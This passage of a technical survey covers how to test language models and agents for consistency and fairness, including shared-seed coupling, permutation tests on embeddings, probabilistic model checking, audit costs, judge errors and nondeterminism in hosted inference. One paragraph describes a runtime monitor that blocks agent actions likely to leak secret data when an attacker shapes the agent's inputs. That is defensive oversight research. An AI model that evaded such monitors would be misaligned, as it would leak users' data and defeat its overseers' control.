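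An agreement rate between two prompts means little without their self-agreements, the rates at which two replies to the same prompt agree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) illustrates this using similarity instead of exact matches, with 30 open-ended prompts, four paraphrases of each, and 20 replies per wording from each of 42 models. Replies to different paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.781, compared with only 0.821 for replies to the same wording, so paraphrasing accounts for a drop of 0.04.

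### Shared random numbers

A tester who controls the random draws can pair two runs by using the same random numbers for both. Under any pairing, both runs end in category i with probability at most min(pᵢ, qᵢ), so they agree with probability at most 1 − TV. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) describes a standard procedure that reaches this limit. It draws answer i for the first prompt and keeps it for the second with probability min(1, qᵢ/pᵢ). Otherwise, it draws a new answer j from those that the second prompt makes more likely, with probability proportional to qⱼ − pⱼ. This procedure requires knowing both distributions.

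Gumbel sampling needs only the shared numbers. For each token i, one draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1. The first run takes the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, and the second takes the one with the smallest −ln(uᵢ)/qᵢ. Each run still has its correct distribution. Daliri and colleagues prove that the two tokens agree with probability at least

(1 − TV)/(1 + TV),

and with probability exactly 1 − TV if there are only two possible tokens. For some distributions, no method that relies on shared numbers alone can do better than this lower bound. But Gumbel sampling often does. For example, let the first prompt give probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the second 1/3 each. The distance is 1/3, and independent draws agree with probability 1/3. The bound guarantees 1/2, and Gumbel sampling achieves 2/3, the maximum. It also came close to the maximum on next-token distributions from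 two Gemma models.

With shared random numbers, matching answers and matching distributions are nearly equivalent requirements for a single token. If the distance between the distributions is at most τ, the tokens match with probability at least 1 − 2τ. Conversely, if the tokens match with probability at least 1 − η, the distance is at most η.

Reusing the same random numbers for both prompts can fail to make longer replies agree. Suppose the first prompt leads to "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and the second leads to "Answer:" followed by "Yes" or "No" with equal probability. The label distributions are identical, but the labels are sampled at different steps with different random numbers, so the answers agree only half the time. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) also reuses random numbers, recording those behind one text and replaying them with a changed prompt to generate variants of student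 writing.

Sharing random numbers can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare distributions. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compared different models on the same prompts with the same random seed, which took up to 75 per cent fewer samples than independent runs to reach the same conclusions. Sharing a seed leaves each model's distribution unchanged, but if the results are positively correlated, their difference varies less. For the last row of the table, the variance falls from 0.162 to 0.072, so fewer than half as many runs are needed.

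Corvelo Benz and colleagues also found that rankings based on pairwise comparisons of replies can change when the models share a seed, even with unlimited data. Agreement also depends on the pairing, so testers should report how they paired the runs. Two real users don't share random numbers, so in the last row of the table their answers would agree 83 per cent of the time, not 92.

### Which requirement suits which aim?

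When a language model advises a single user, its answers should match. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs the same answer every time, however the question is worded. If the evidence is evenly split, the model can say so each time, which is more useful than a random "yes" or "no". Matching answers aren't necessarily accurate, since a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

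Benchmarks already use measures of this kind. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports how often the answer to the original question differs from the majority answer across paraphrases, and how often a set of paraphrases produces more than one answer. The second rate depends heavily on the number of paraphrases. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 whatever the wording, ten independently sampled answers include both "yes" and "no" 65 per cent of the time. Comparing majority answers can miss changes in the distribution. *Compared to What?* points out that if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the preferred answer stays the same, so a count of changed answers does not include the shift.

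When the goal is equal treatment of groups, the distributions should match. If a model has to choose between equally qualified applicants, choosing at random is fair, but requiring agreement would penalise it. Agreement can also be too weak a requirement. If a model never rejects applicants from one group and rejects 5 per cent of those from another, the agreement is 0.95, even though all the rejections fall on one group.

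Concealing a secret also calls for matching distributions, with a very small tolerance. A system that prints a new random number each time almost never gives the same output twice, but it leaks nothing. An error message that appears in 1 per cent of runs under one secret and never under the other gives the secret away when it appears, yet the outputs under the two secrets can still agree with probability 0.99.

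In open-ended writing, two requests for a story should usually produce different stories, so high agreement is a defect. The distribution of some quality, such as length or originality, should match instead. *AlienBench* (2026) compares the average novelty of descriptions of alien creatures under six wordings of the request. The rank correlation between models' scores under two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75, so the choice of wording affects which models look most original. Even equal averages would not guarantee equal distributions, because one wording could produce texts that are all moderately original and another a mixture of very original and very ordinary ones.

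In simulations of people's preferences, some differences between distributions are desirable. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) measures shifts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Adding a persona to the prompt shifted the distribution by 0.13, and specifying an age shifted it by 0.33. Whether the age shift is a fault depends on how much real people's preferences vary with age.

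### Harmless changes of wording

Exact distributional equality is usually too strict for language models. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, writing his initials with and without dots. The probability of "yes" was 0.870 without dots and 0.948 with them, based on 168,700 replies to each prompt. With so many replies, a test of exact equality is certain to reject. The figure caption gives the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not have been the only difference.

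Acharyya and colleagues propose testing a new prompt against a whole set of equivalent wordings. Their test estimates the probability of "yes" for several of these wordings and rejects the new prompt only if its estimate is far from all of theirs. The test shows whether a change matters more than rewording does, but not whether the model is consistent. For example, if equivalent wordings give probabilities from 0.2 to 0.9, almost any new prompt will pass.

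*Compared to What?* raises the same issue for tests of bias. On 919 medical exam questions, changing the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9 per cent of cases, but paraphrasing one sentence did so in 14.1 per cent. In a separate study of medical triage with two Llama models, 14 of 24 comparisons showed a larger effect than random variation between replies to the same prompt. Only two of those 14 effects were also significantly larger than the effect of paraphrasing, though the two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop. These results are evidence against the models being specially sensitive to gender. They don't show that the models are reliable, because paraphrasing a sentence can also change the answer.

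### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, offer a test of distributional equality for free text. The null hypothesis is that the original and the changed prompt produce exactly the same distribution of replies. The test has four steps:

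1. Draw k replies to each prompt. Convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Most of the experiments use OpenAI's embedding model ada-002.
2. Compute the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, for all pairs of replies to the original prompt. Do the same for all pairs with one reply to each prompt.
3. Measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two collections of similarities. This is the effect size.
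4. Pool the 2k replies, split them at random into two new groups, and recompute the effect size. Repeat this many times. The p-value is essentially the share of random splits with an effect at least as large as the observed one.

The permutation test should shuffle whole replies rather than similarities, because similarities that share a reply are not independent. If the null hypothesis is true, all splits of the replies are equally likely, so the p-value is valid for any embedding.

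The test can miss a difference between the two distributions because it leaves out the similarities among replies to the changed prompt. Suppose that similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, and that the original and changed prompts give answer i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ. The test then compares Σ pᵢ² with Σ pᵢqᵢ. If the original prompt gives "yes" and "no" half the time each, both sums are 1/2 for any mix of "yes" and "no" from the changed prompt, even if it always gives "yes". Exchanging the roles of the two prompts would reveal the difference in that case. A better remedy is to include the missing similarities and compute Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ² − 2Σ pᵢqᵢ, which equals Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² and is zero only when the distributions are equal.

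In the first experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the replies unchanged and four others, such as a comedian or a child, to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, no medical role had a significant effect, but the other roles did in five of eight tests. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust. Gemma-2-9B fits this conclusion, since only three roles, all medical, changed its replies. But Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern as the large models, and two other small models showed no significant effects. A test may also have missed an effect because it was too weak.

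The second experiment changed either an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's name, or a relevant one, such as cholesterol, in requests for advice on heart disease. Rauba and colleagues' conference poster reports that, with false alarms limited to 5 per cent, the test detected 23 per cent of the relevant changes for Mistral-7B, the best result, and 4 per cent for GPT-3.5. When the test missed a relevant change, the model may have ignored it, or the similarity of the surrounding text may have hidden a changed recommendation, and the test doesn't show which.

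In the third experiment, Rauba and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and compared eight models with GPT-4. Only Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM-135M differed significantly from it, both with p = 0.02. For GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, p was 0.10. They took this to mean that most of the models are aligned with GPT-4, but the test probably lacks power, since it can't reliably distinguish GPT-2 from GPT-4.

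The choice of embedding changes the main result. These are the effect sizes with four embedding models, where an asterisk means p < 0.05. The ada-002 values are those reported for GPT-3.5 in the first experiment.

| Role | ada-002 | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.03* | 0.03* | 0.02* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.19 | 0.05* | 0.04* | 0.02* |
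| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09* | 0.08* | 0.05* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Robot from the future | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Conference reviewer | 0.28* | 0.14* | 0.13* | 0.13* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

The replies seem stable under medical roles with ada-002, but every role has a significant effect with any of the other three embeddings. Because the p-values are valid for any embedding, the most plausible reading is that the medical roles did change the replies and the test with ada-002 did not detect the change. Rauba and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of roles is similar across embeddings. This is true of Jasper, Stella and Kalm, but with ada-002 the comedian ranks below the robot and the reviewer.

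The results also depend on the choice of distance. All eight roles had significant effects under three versions of energy distance, but only two did under the Jensen–Shannon divergence. An auditor could therefore get either verdict by choosing the embedding or the distance after seeing the results. Effect sizes are comparable only when the embedding and distance are the same, and even then an effect size of 0.2 has no fixed practical meaning.

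### Choosing the outcome label

A discrete label makes the result easier to interpret, but it has to fit the purpose. Using the exact text as the label is too strict for long replies, because "Take one tablet" and "One tablet is enough" would count as a disagreement. There are also so many possible texts that comparing their distributions is practically impossible.

The first token of the reply is a much simpler label. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses it to detect whether a provider has changed a model, which is then a standard comparison of two finite distributions. The first token is enough for this task because any difference counts as a change. It is less useful for judging advice, since two replies that begin with "The" can recommend opposite things.

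A second model can also judge the replies. *Latent Undertow* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the replies in each of 594 pairs were equivalent in content, depth and the decision to comply or refuse. Such judgements are enough to measure agreement but may not define categories. A judge might consider "one tablet" and "two tablets" each equivalent to "one or two tablets", but not to each other. Without categories, there are no probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ to compare, so for distributional equality the judge has to assign each reply to a category separately.

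Merging categories can only raise agreement and lower the total variation distance, so coarse labels make a model look more consistent. Suppose a model gives this advice to patients with two different names:

| Advice | First name | Second name |
|---|---|---|
| See a doctor today | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| See a doctor this week | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Stay at home | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The total variation distance is 0.4. If the label records only whether the model recommends a doctor, both names get probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the distance falls to 0 and the agreement rises from 0.26 to 0.52. When the goal is to protect a secret, the observer chooses which details to look at, so passing the test with one coarse label gives little protection.

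Labelling errors affect the two requirements in opposite ways, because they can make consistent advice look inconsistent and unequal treatment look more equal than it is. Suppose a judge randomly confuses "yes" and "no" in 10 per cent of replies. A model that always answers "yes" then appears to agree with itself only 82 per cent of the time, and a real gap of 0.078 between two prompts appears as only 0.062.

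## Can these logics state requirements on language models and agents, and at what cost?

These logics can state many useful requirements on language models and agents, but exact checkers handle only very short texts or toy environments. Sampling works for longer texts and real tasks. However, measuring the difference in refusal rates between the two prompts in each of 100 pairs takes hundreds of thousands of replies.

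### Text generation as a Markov chain

If each prefix is a state and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, texts of 20 tokens give 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, states. A formula that links two runs step by step needs pairs of prefixes, and there are about 10¹⁸⁸ pairs. An exact checker therefore has to leave out almost all of these states and pairs.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool called LLMChecker. At each prefix, the tool keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has k tokens. All other continuations lead to a "rest" state, where the run ends. The user supplies a function that gives each text a numerical score, for example positive if the text leans male and negative if it leans female. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of a PCTL formula.

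In one experiment, the tool continued "The player won because" by five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15:

| Model | States | Total time | Text leans male | Text leans female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.0020 | 0.0001 |
| Genstruct-7B | 28,528 | 55 minutes | 0.0224 | 0.0011 |
| Llama-2-7B | 188,108 | 9 hours | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 13 hours | 0.0365 | 0.0030 |

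These probabilities are exact for the cut tree but not for the language model. If every step keeps 80 per cent of the probability, 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, is left after five tokens, and the unexamined 67 per cent is in the rest state. A step can keep more if its last token takes the total above α, or less if it reaches the limit k first. The true probability lies between the computed value and that value plus the unexamined share. For Mistral-7B, the chance of a male-leaning text could therefore be anywhere from 0.04 to about 0.7. In an experiment on the readability of ten-token texts, with α = 0.6 and k = 3, the unexamined share could exceed 99 per cent.

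Cuts do less harm when the aim is to prove that something can happen. Given the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B closely reproduced the next words with probability 0.33 and Gemma-2B with probability 0.06. The cuts can only leave out matches, so the true probabilities are at least this high.

The method does not extend to long texts. Keeping three tokens at each of 20 steps gives 3.5 billion texts. Even if those three tokens covered 90 per cent of the probability at every step, the tree would contain only 12 per cent of the total probability after 20 steps.

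PCTL formulas concern single runs. Gross and colleagues come close to a relational check when they replace "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock" and compare the results. The probability of a male-leaning text was clearly higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock". A relational version would require the difference to be at most τ. It wouldn't need pairs of prefixes, because each probability depends on one run only. But it would have to account for the probability left unexamined for each prompt, since the computed difference can be off by up to the larger of these two amounts. The experiment used α = 0.95 and three tokens, so the possible error is about 0.14 even if the limit on the number of tokens never applied. Reducing it to 0.01 would require keeping 99.7 per cent of the probability at every step.

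### Language models that choose actions

An agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as calling a search tool, and reading the result. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb check agents in small Markov decision processes. Their tool describes the current state in a prompt, converts the model's answer into an action, and adds the states this action can lead to. The result is an ordinary Markov chain, which Storm can check.

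The tasks were to drive a taxi without running out of fuel, to cross a frozen lake and to trade shares without going bankrupt. The five models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the results can't be used to predict how current frontier systems would perform. In the taxi task, three of the models were certain to run out of fuel and the other two never did. On the lake, a 4 × 4 grid where moves often slip sideways, four models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

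The fifth model, Mistral 7B, never fell into the water, but its agent could reach only four squares, and every route to the goal passes through at least seven. The published numbers of states and transitions match an agent that always answers "up" and slides along the top edge. A requirement to stay out of the water therefore needs to be paired with a requirement to reach the goal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of agent verification by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it correctly and safely. In one study it cites, blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks successful by this measure in most settings.

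A relational check could compare two Markov chains, each built from a different description of the same lake. With 17 states in each chain, there are only 289 pairs of states, few enough for an exact HyperPCTL checker.

The greater difficulty is that Gross and colleagues fix the random seed, so the model always gives the same answer in the same state. A model that answers "go" or "stay" at random will eventually leave a square, but with a fixed seed it may stay there forever. The check therefore covers one seeded agent, not the random one that users would meet. Checking the random agent requires the probability of each action in each state, which the software they used to run the models didn't provide.

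### Three requirements as formulas

Let the starting state of a run contain everything the model receives at the beginning, including instructions, user data and the request. The first requirement is that a paraphrase leaves the probability of refusal unchanged. If the label qᵢ marks all starting states that contain some wording of question i, the formula is

∀s.∀s′. for each i: (qᵢ_s ∧ qᵢ_s′) ⇒ |P(◇refused_s) − P(◇refused_s′)| ≤ τ.

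The guard is outside P, so the gap doesn't shrink as it did with implications inside P.

The second requirement is that an irrelevant attribute of the user, such as a name, leaves the probability of each tool call unchanged. Let taskᵢ mark the starting states of task i, which differ only in this attribute:

∀s.∀s′. for each i and each tool t: (taskᵢ_s ∧ taskᵢ_s′) ⇒ |P(◇callₜ_s) − P(◇callₜ_s′)| ≤ τ.

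This formula covers whether the agent ever calls a tool, but not how often or in what order. Replacing ◇callₜ with (¬call) U callₜ, where "call" means a call to any tool, covers which tool the agent calls first. An agent that checks some users' identity before looking up their account, and other users' identity only afterwards, would satisfy the original formula but violate the new one.

The third requirement is that two runs of the same task usually end in the same state, for example with the same entries in a database. In HyperPCTL*, with both runs starting from that task, it reads

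P^(π,π′)(for some final state f: ◇(end ∧ f)_π ∧ ◇(end ∧ f)_π′) ≥ c.

This requires matching answers, while the first two require matching distributions. It suits tasks with one correct result, such as refunding an order, but not a free choice between two equally good flights. The label f should omit details that always differ, such as timestamps and confirmation numbers.

### Users and tools: random or free?

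An agent's run also depends on what users write and what tools return. If a simulated user draws its replies at random, the whole system is a Markov chain and a tester can sample it. The test result holds for that simulated user, just as a fairness certificate holds for one population.

If the user may write anything, their replies are free choices and the system is a Markov decision process. A scheduler represents a user's strategy, and the requirement has to hold for every strategy that doesn't depend on the attribute under test. If strategies could depend on the user's name, for example, users with one name could ask to cancel an order and users with another to change it, and an agent that treats everyone alike would still call different tools.

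Sampling can rarely cover all strategies. With three possible replies at each of ten turns, there are already 59,049 fixed scripts, and each would need its own comparison.

Some parts of a system can behave arbitrarily while others behave randomly. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, assume that an attacker can influence the instructions and data an agent receives but cannot change the error rates of the agent's tools. Their monitor bounds the probability that a run breaks a policy, such as a ban on sending secret data to outsiders, and blocks an action if the bound is too high.

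The bound doesn't assume that errors are independent. Suppose a classifier gives two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing secret data. The probability that at least one does is 0.59 if the two events are independent, but it can be as high as 0.70 if they are not. A monitor that rounds each probability to yes or no would let both messages through. But the policy concerns a single run, so the monitor can't detect that an agent shares data more readily for some users than for others.

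### Runs of different lengths

Self-composition moves all copies forward together, one step at a time, which suits programs that run in lockstep but not agents. Suppose an agent always searches for a flight and then books it, but in half its runs it adds a reasoning step in between. Two independent runs match step by step only half the time, even though the agent always calls the same tools in the same order.

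The three formulas above avoid this problem because "eventually" doesn't depend on when something happens, but a formula such as "at every step, both runs call the same tool" does. *Introducing Asynchronicity to Probabilistic Hyperproperties* extends HyperPCTL with stutter-schedulers, rules that decide whether a run takes its next step or waits. In a formula, the stutter-scheduler for each run comes after the quantifiers over schedulers and states. *HyperATL* (2022) has no probabilities but uses a similar device, an extra player that decides when a system waits.

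For the race between two threads, the extended formula requires that, for any scheduler and any two secrets, some pattern of waiting makes the final value of l equally likely for both. Such a pattern exists for the fair scheduler. With h = 0, thread 1 can waste its first two turns, so that it needs four turns to finish, just as it does with h = 1. The probability of l = 1 is then 1/16 in both cases. (The paper suggests delaying the other thread in the run with the smaller secret, which would make the difference larger.)

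The formula is true if adding delays could repair the leak, but the program still leaks without them. For an agent, the formula would likewise show only that one could make two sets of runs look alike, not that they are alike.

Checking the extended logic also takes a lot of computation. The prototype finished only for the race with secrets 0 and 1, a seven-state model, which took 16 seconds. With secrets 0 and 2, it had not finished after an hour. To make the problem manageable, the experiments checked whether some scheduler satisfies the formula instead of whether all do. This makes the formula easy to satisfy without any waiting, because a scheduler that always runs thread 2 first ends with l = 2 for every secret.

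A tester with logs of an agent's runs can take a simpler approach: keep only the tool calls and compare them across runs by position. An extra search in one run would still shift all its later calls, so the tester may also want to merge repeated calls. The remaining sequence can serve as the outcome label of the whole run. But if an observer can see how long the agent takes, the running time is part of the output, and the tester must keep it.

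### Sequential tests for agents

Some recent work applies Wald's SPRT to agents, but mostly to questions about single runs or single debates. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses it to decide when several language models should stop debating. If the evidence is against useful convergence, the test ends with "no consensus", and a person or a stronger model can take over. The test's error limits apply to two calibrated hypotheses. An ordinary SPRT also assumes that each round adds independent evidence, which is doubtful when the models respond to each other's answers.

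*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tests whether an agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model, and returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". An SPRT needs about 54 runs on average to distinguish a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.8 with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, if the true rate is one of the two. A test with a fixed sample size needs about 100. Bhardwaj reports that the SPRT saved 78 per cent of runs in experiments with five models.

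The rule for comparing two versions with a fixed number of runs detects drops in the success rate less reliably than the paper claims. It returns "fail" only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least δ. If the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop is smaller than δ about half the time, so the rule detects the drop only about half the time, not with the claimed probability of 1 − β.

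AgentAssay also includes relations between two runs. For example, changing the order of the retrieved documents should not change the facts in an answer. The probability of violating such a relation is a probabilistic hyperproperty, with a single probability taken over two runs. As with paraphrases, the violation rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, which here is how often two answers to the same input differ in their facts.

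A brief search found no study that states a requirement on language-model agents in a probabilistic hyperlogic and tests it with a guaranteed error limit. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026, define a safety property as a formula about one plan, which makes it a trace property.

### What an audit costs

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the gap in refusal probability for each of 100 prompt pairs to within 0.05, with a 5 per cent risk that any of the 100 estimates is further off. One way is to estimate each of the 200 probabilities to within 0.025 and allow each a failure probability of 0.05/200. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

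N = ln(2 · 200/0.05) / (2 · 0.025²) ≈ 7,190

replies per prompt, or 1.44 million in total. Applying the inequality directly to each difference reduces this to 3,318 replies per prompt, or about 664,000 in total.

This precision can certify only fairly loose tolerances. A pair passes at τ = 0.1 if its estimated gap is at most 0.05, but at τ = 0.05 it passes only if the estimated gap is zero.

The second requirement, on tool calls, needs only slightly more runs if the agent has several tools. Ten tools give 1,000 gaps to estimate, but each run supplies data on all ten tools. The stricter error limit raises the total to about 848,000 runs.

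Estimating the average agreement over all prompt pairs takes far fewer replies. To get within 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence, an auditor can choose a random prompt pair 185 times and draw one new reply to each prompt each time, for a total of 370 replies. But this average can hide serious problems. If 95 pairs always agree and five never do, the average is still 0.95.

Prices per run vary enormously. Bhardwaj's 7,605 test runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each, but he estimates that a complex run with a frontier model costs $5 to $15. The table applies 3 cents and $5 to the four calculations:

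| Estimate | Runs | At 3 cents | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gaps, error split between two probabilities | 1,438,000 | $43,000 | $7.2 million |
| 100 gaps, inequality applied to differences | 664,000 | $20,000 | $3.3 million |
| 1,000 gaps for ten tools | 848,000 | $25,000 | $4.2 million |
| Average agreement | 370 | $11 | $1,850 |

For single replies, the cost depends on the number of tokens. If a prompt and its reply total 500 tokens, 1.44 million calls use about 719 million tokens, which cost about $719 for every dollar the provider charges per million tokens. An audit of short replies can therefore be affordable even when the same audit of agents isn't.

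An auditor needs far fewer model calls if the first token decides the outcome, as when a prompt asks for "yes" or "no", and the auditor has access to the model's token probabilities. One call per prompt then gives the exact distribution, so 200 calls replace hundreds of thousands.

### Errors by the judge

Someone or something has to decide whether each reply is a refusal, and auditors often use a second language model as the judge. Suppose it wrongly labels a fraction a of other replies as refusals and misses a fraction b of real refusals. If the true probability of refusal is p, the judge reports refusals with probability

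p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b).

If a and b are the same for both prompts, a cancels out in the comparison, and the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, this factor is 0.8, so a true gap of 0.05 appears as 0.04. To estimate the true gap as precisely as before, the auditor has to divide the observed gap by 0.8 and collect 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many replies. The largest audit in the table would grow from 1.44 million replies to about 2.25 million.

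The judge may also make more mistakes with one prompt than with the other, for example because one wording leads to long apologies before a helpful answer. Suppose that both prompts have a refusal probability of 0.30 and that b is 0.10 for both, but a is 0.02 for the first and 0.08 for the second. The judge then reports 0.284 and 0.326, a gap of 0.042 although the true probabilities are equal. Unequal errors can also hide a real gap. If the second prompt's true refusal probability were 0.25, the judge would report 0.285 for it, almost the same as for the first. Sampling more replies doesn't help in either case, because it only makes the estimates of the wrong probabilities more precise.

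The auditor therefore needs to measure the judge's errors separately for each condition. Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend testing such classifiers on examples with known labels and computing a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate. This bound limits how much of the gap could be due to the judge's errors, but it isn't enough to correct the gap. Estimating an error rate near 5 per cent to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled replies. To estimate b, these must all be real refusals, which may be rare.

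Bhardwaj instead treats the agent and its judge as a single random process. This keeps the statistics valid, but the error limits apply to the probability that the judge approves a run, not the probability that the agent succeeds. Hiding the prompt and the user's attributes from the judge removes one source of unequal errors, though the reply may still reveal them. The auditor may not need a judge for the third requirement, because an ordinary program can compare two final databases.

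## What goes wrong when the sampled system is a hosted language model?

The sampling guarantees in the previous sections assume that the runs for each condition are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A tester can arrange this for a simulator, but a hosted language model runs on a provider's servers, and the tester can only send it prompts and receive replies through an API. The provider controls the hardware, the default settings and the model itself, and handles other customers' requests on the same machines. An error limit of 5 per cent covers chance variation in the draws, but not changes in the hardware, settings, model or load.

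### Temperature

A language model computes a score zᵢ for each token i and draws that token with probability

e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The user can usually set the temperature T. Lowering it from 1 to 1/2 squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Temperature 0 stands for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

Suppose that the answer is a single token, "yes" or "no". In the first pair of prompts, one prompt gives these answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 1, and the other gives 0.45 and 0.55. In the second pair, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10 for one prompt, and 0.60 and 0.40 for the other. The total variation distances are:

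| Temperature | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| limit at 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.15, the first pair passes at temperature 1 and fails at 0.5, while the second pair fails at 1 and passes at 0.2. A verdict therefore applies only to the temperature at which it was tested.

For longer replies, temperature can change which answer is more likely. Suppose a model has ten ways of wording "yes", each with probability 0.055, and one way of wording "no", with probability 0.45. If every wording starts with a different token, the probability of "yes" is 0.55 at temperature 1 and 0.13 at temperature 0.5, and it approaches 0 as the temperature does.

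*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that many hosted services behave differently at temperature 0 than their behaviour at very low temperatures would suggest, perhaps because hard-coded rules treat 0 as a special case. The distribution also depends on cutoffs for unlikely tokens, penalties for repetition and default instructions. Providers choose these settings, usually without documenting them, according to *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting swapped models.

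### Why greedy decoding varies

Greedy decoding should give the same reply to a prompt every time, but on a shared server it often doesn't. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

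Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The programs that compute a model's next token split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Another common explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs) add up parallel results in whatever order they finish, but these programs generally avoid this, so the same batch gives the same result every time.

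In the company's experiment, Qwen3-235B generated 1,000 replies to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0. There were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply. Then 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". If the outcome label is the exact text, two randomly chosen replies match less than 8 per cent of the time, because the probability of a match can't exceed that of the most common outcome. They match about 98 per cent of the time if the label is only the birthplace phrase.

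Thinking Machines then replaced the relevant programs with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. After this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 short replies rose from 26 to 55 seconds, or to 42 seconds after some optimisation.

Hardware and batch size can also change a model's results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With greedy decoding and the common 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these settings. The abstract describes this as a variation of up to 9 per cent, which understates the spread, because 12 scores can only have that standard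 deviation if the best and worst differ by at least six problems, or 20 percentage points.

With 32-bit numbers, the model's accuracy on these problems didn't vary. On a larger set of problems, replies diverged between settings for over 90 per cent of the examples with BF16 and for 2.2 per cent with 32-bit numbers. But 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32 bits. It uses 34 per cent less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic and keeps divergence below 3.4 per cent.

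Rounding also affects random sampling. In one example from the paper, the probability of the token "know" was 49.8 per cent under one setting and 46.6 per cent under another. A shift of 3.2 percentage points matters when the tolerance is 0.05.

Yuan and colleagues also found that average accuracy at temperature 0.7 differed between settings, and they attribute most of this to limited precision. But with 16 runs on each of the 30 problems, the largest standard deviation across settings was 1.9 percentage points, and sampling noise alone can produce up to 2.3. These results therefore don't show that rounding shifts the average. Rounding is more likely to stop a fixed random seed from reproducing the same reply, which undermines comparisons that rely on shared random numbers.

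### Runs that depend on one another

Varying batch sizes cause problems mainly because requests sent during the same busy minute share the same load, so their rounding errors are related. If each request's batch size were drawn independently, the replies would be independent draws from a mixture of distributions, which a tester can sample like any other distribution.

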